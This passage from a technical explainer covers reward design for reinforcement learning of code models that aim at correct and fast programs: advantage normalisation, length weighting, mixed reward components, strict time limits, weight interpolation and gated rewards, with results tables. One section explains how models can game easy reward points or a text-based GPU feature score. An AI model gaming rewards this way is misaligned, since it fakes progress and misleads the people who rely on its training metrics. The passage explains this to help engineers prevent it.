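The first change was to increase the number of rollouts per prompt. If 5% of programs succeed, 66% of groups of eight contain no success, compared with 44% of groups of sixteen. A larger group also gives a better estimate of the average reward, which matters when each measurement is noisy.

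Larger training batches had the biggest reported effect. Besides improving correctness, they raised the share of correct programs in the fastest half by up to 35% and in the fastest 30% by up to 60%. These are relative gains, and the largest across several rewards. The team attributes the gains to steadier updates, because timing errors average out over more programs.

The team's choice not to divide advantages by the standard deviation matters most when successes are rare. With rewards of −1 and +1, a single success in a group of sixteen has an advantage of 1.9 without the division and 3.9 with it. In a group with eight successes and eight failures, the advantages are +1 and −1 either way. The division thus gives extra weight to lone successes, some of which may be slow programs that were measured as fast by chance.

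Another change corrects for length. Each token in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage, so long rollouts have more influence on the update. The team therefore weights the average reward by the number of tokens $L_j$ in each rollout:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{\sum_j L_j R_j}{\sum_j L_j}$$

Suppose a correct answer of 5,000 tokens earns +1 and a wrong answer of 15,000 tokens earns −1. The ordinary average reward is 0, and the update pushes down three times as many tokens as it pushes up. The length-weighted average is −0.5, which gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. Multiplying these by the lengths gives +7,500 and −7,500, so the two pushes balance.

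The team also divides the total by a fixed 32,768 tokens instead of by each rollout's length. Otherwise, a long wrong answer would get a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

Finally, timings can become outdated because the machines that generate and time the programs run separately from those that update the model. Finished rollouts may wait in a queue while the policy and the speed of the timing service change. Discarding rollouts more than 30 updates old improved scores by 5%. For the same reason, the team does not store old rollouts for reuse.

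### Points that are too easy to earn

Combined rewards often include points for things other than correctness and speed, such as compiling. These points give a weak model something to learn from, but the total reward can then rise even when the programs don't improve.

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested such mixtures on diffusion code models, which fill in a masked program over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The rewards had no speed term. Their components were format (the answer contains code), syntax (the code parses), a score from an automatic code checker, similarity to a reference solution, and the share of tests passed. The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench, where a task counted as solved only if all three sampled programs passed.

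| Reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9% | 3.6% |
| Tests and format | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Tests, format and syntax | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| All five components | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| Code checker only | 15.5% | 4.0% |

In the mixed runs, the format and syntax scores rose quickly to near their maximum, while the test score stayed low and noisy. The total reward grew with each added component, mostly because the format and syntax points were easy to earn. For DiffuCoder, every mixture lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench. For Dream-Coder, which did very badly when trained on tests alone, every mixture raised accuracy, though one raised it by only 0.3 points. The runs used a single random seed, so the smaller differences mean little.

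A high total reward does not by itself prove gaming. Easy components, such as the format point, affect the policy only while some rollouts in a group earn them and others do not. Once every rollout earns the format point, it raises each reward and the group's average equally, so it cancels out of the advantages. It still keeps the total reward high, so engineers need to plot each component separately. A requirement that nearly every program already meets can also be moved into the gate, where it no longer earns points.

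Extra reward components are most useful when they add information that the tests don't provide. CudaPerf adds a score for code features that usually make GPU programs fast, such as reading neighbouring memory addresses together. A small neural network learned the score by comparing fast and slow kernels. On KernelBench, adding this score to the measured reward raised correctness within five attempts from 84% to 93% and the average speedup from 4.3 to 6.4.

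A model could still game the score, because the system calculates the features from the program's text. For example, one feature gives full marks to any kernel that uses 128 to 256 threads per block, even if it uses them poorly. The formula also adds the score to every candidate's reward, so incorrect programs can earn credit, as they can with an additive speed reward. Adding the score only for correct programs would prevent this.

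### Time limits that no single program can meet

A gate can still lower correctness if its speed requirement is too strict. Chambon and colleagues tried setting a separate time limit for each test, based on how long human solutions took on it. A program failed if it exceeded the limit on more than 10% of the tests.

Different solutions are fast on different tests. One may handle long lists well, and another may be best on lists with many repeated values. If the time limit for each test is based on the solutions that did well on that test, there can be hardly any single program that meets all the limits. Even when each limit was set so that 80% of human solutions met it, correctness was only 35.1% after 5,000 steps, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% for runs with other speed rewards. The strictest version, based on the fastest 30%, reached 31.0%.

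These limits did not improve speed either. With the three versions, 19–22% of programs were correct and in the fastest half, compared with 26.8% for the ranking reward at the same step. So many groups had equal rewards that the team stopped the runs halfway. The ranking reward is less strict because it averages over tests, so a fast result on one test can offset a slow result on another.

### The correctness–efficiency frontier

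Zheng and colleagues found that training with stricter tests, which include longer inputs, replaced slow programs with wrong ones on hard problems. They plotted the two kinds of failure against each other and found that the models fell along a single curve, which they call the correctness–efficiency frontier.

It is possible to move along the frontier without more training. If $\theta_{\text{loose}}$ and $\theta_{\text{strict}}$ are the weights of models trained with loose and strict tests, a new model has the weights

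$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}$$

Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 give a mixture of the two, and values above 1 go past the strict model towards more efficient code. In the 32-billion-parameter model that could run code while reasoning, the share of hard problems solved barely changed for $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 1.5. At more extreme values, more answers ran out of tokens before producing a usable program.

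With $\alpha = 2$, programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's on the 141 medium and hard problems that both solved. Where the strict model's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast on average. Adjusting a finished model this way takes little compute, but it pushes the policy further towards wrong answers and, at $\alpha = 2$, possibly past the range where the solve rate is stable.

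Chambon and colleagues argue that collapsed and two-gate rewards avoid this tradeoff. Their results for the 7-billion-parameter model support this claim, since the collapsed reward raised the share of correct programs in the fastest half by more than 10 points with almost no loss of correctness. The results for Qwen 2.5 32B are less favourable. All four models in the table trained on the stronger tests.

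| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest half | Correct on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 60.0% | 28.7% | 51.9% |
| Collapsed, ranking | 55.7% | 39.6% | 49.1% |
| Collapsed, time limit | 48.2% | 31.2% | 45.6% |
| Two-gate, ranking in steps | 59.6% | 36.3% | 52.4% |

Correctness fell by 4.3 points with the collapsed ranking reward and by nearly 12 with the time limit. Chance accounted for differences of about 2 points in the other two models, so it is unlikely to explain either drop. The paper describes correctness as preserved because it compares these models with one that was trained on the original, weaker tests and scored 54.8%. The model trained with the time limit scored lower than that one too.

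The two-gate reward kept correctness on both sets of problems, and the share of fast programs was still 7.6 points higher than with training for correctness alone. It gives slow correct programs a higher reward than wrong ones, while the collapsed reward scores them the same, which may be why the two-gate reward protected this model's correctness better. With CWM 32B, both rewards kept correctness within about 1.5 points of correctness-only training, so the choice between them mattered less.

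Hard problems outside the training set are a more demanding test. On the hard part of LiveCodeBench, CWM 32B solved 29.8% of problems after training for correctness alone on the original tests, 26.9% after training for correctness alone on the stronger tests, and 25.8% after training with the collapsed ranking reward. Most of the drop therefore came with the stronger tests, as expected from the frontier. The speed reward led to a further drop of about one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

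LiveCodeBench scores also disadvantage the faster models, because the team removed the time limits and gave full credit to very slow correct programs. On the hard problems in DMC-Optim, where the model solved about half, the collapsed reward caused no loss of correctness compared with training on the original tests. Gated rewards seem to avoid the tradeoff on problems well within a model's ability, but there is less evidence that they avoid it near the limit of that ability. An average over all problems can hide this difference. The 4-point drop on hard LiveCodeBench problems is only 2.5 points overall, because the model still solved 98% of the easy ones.
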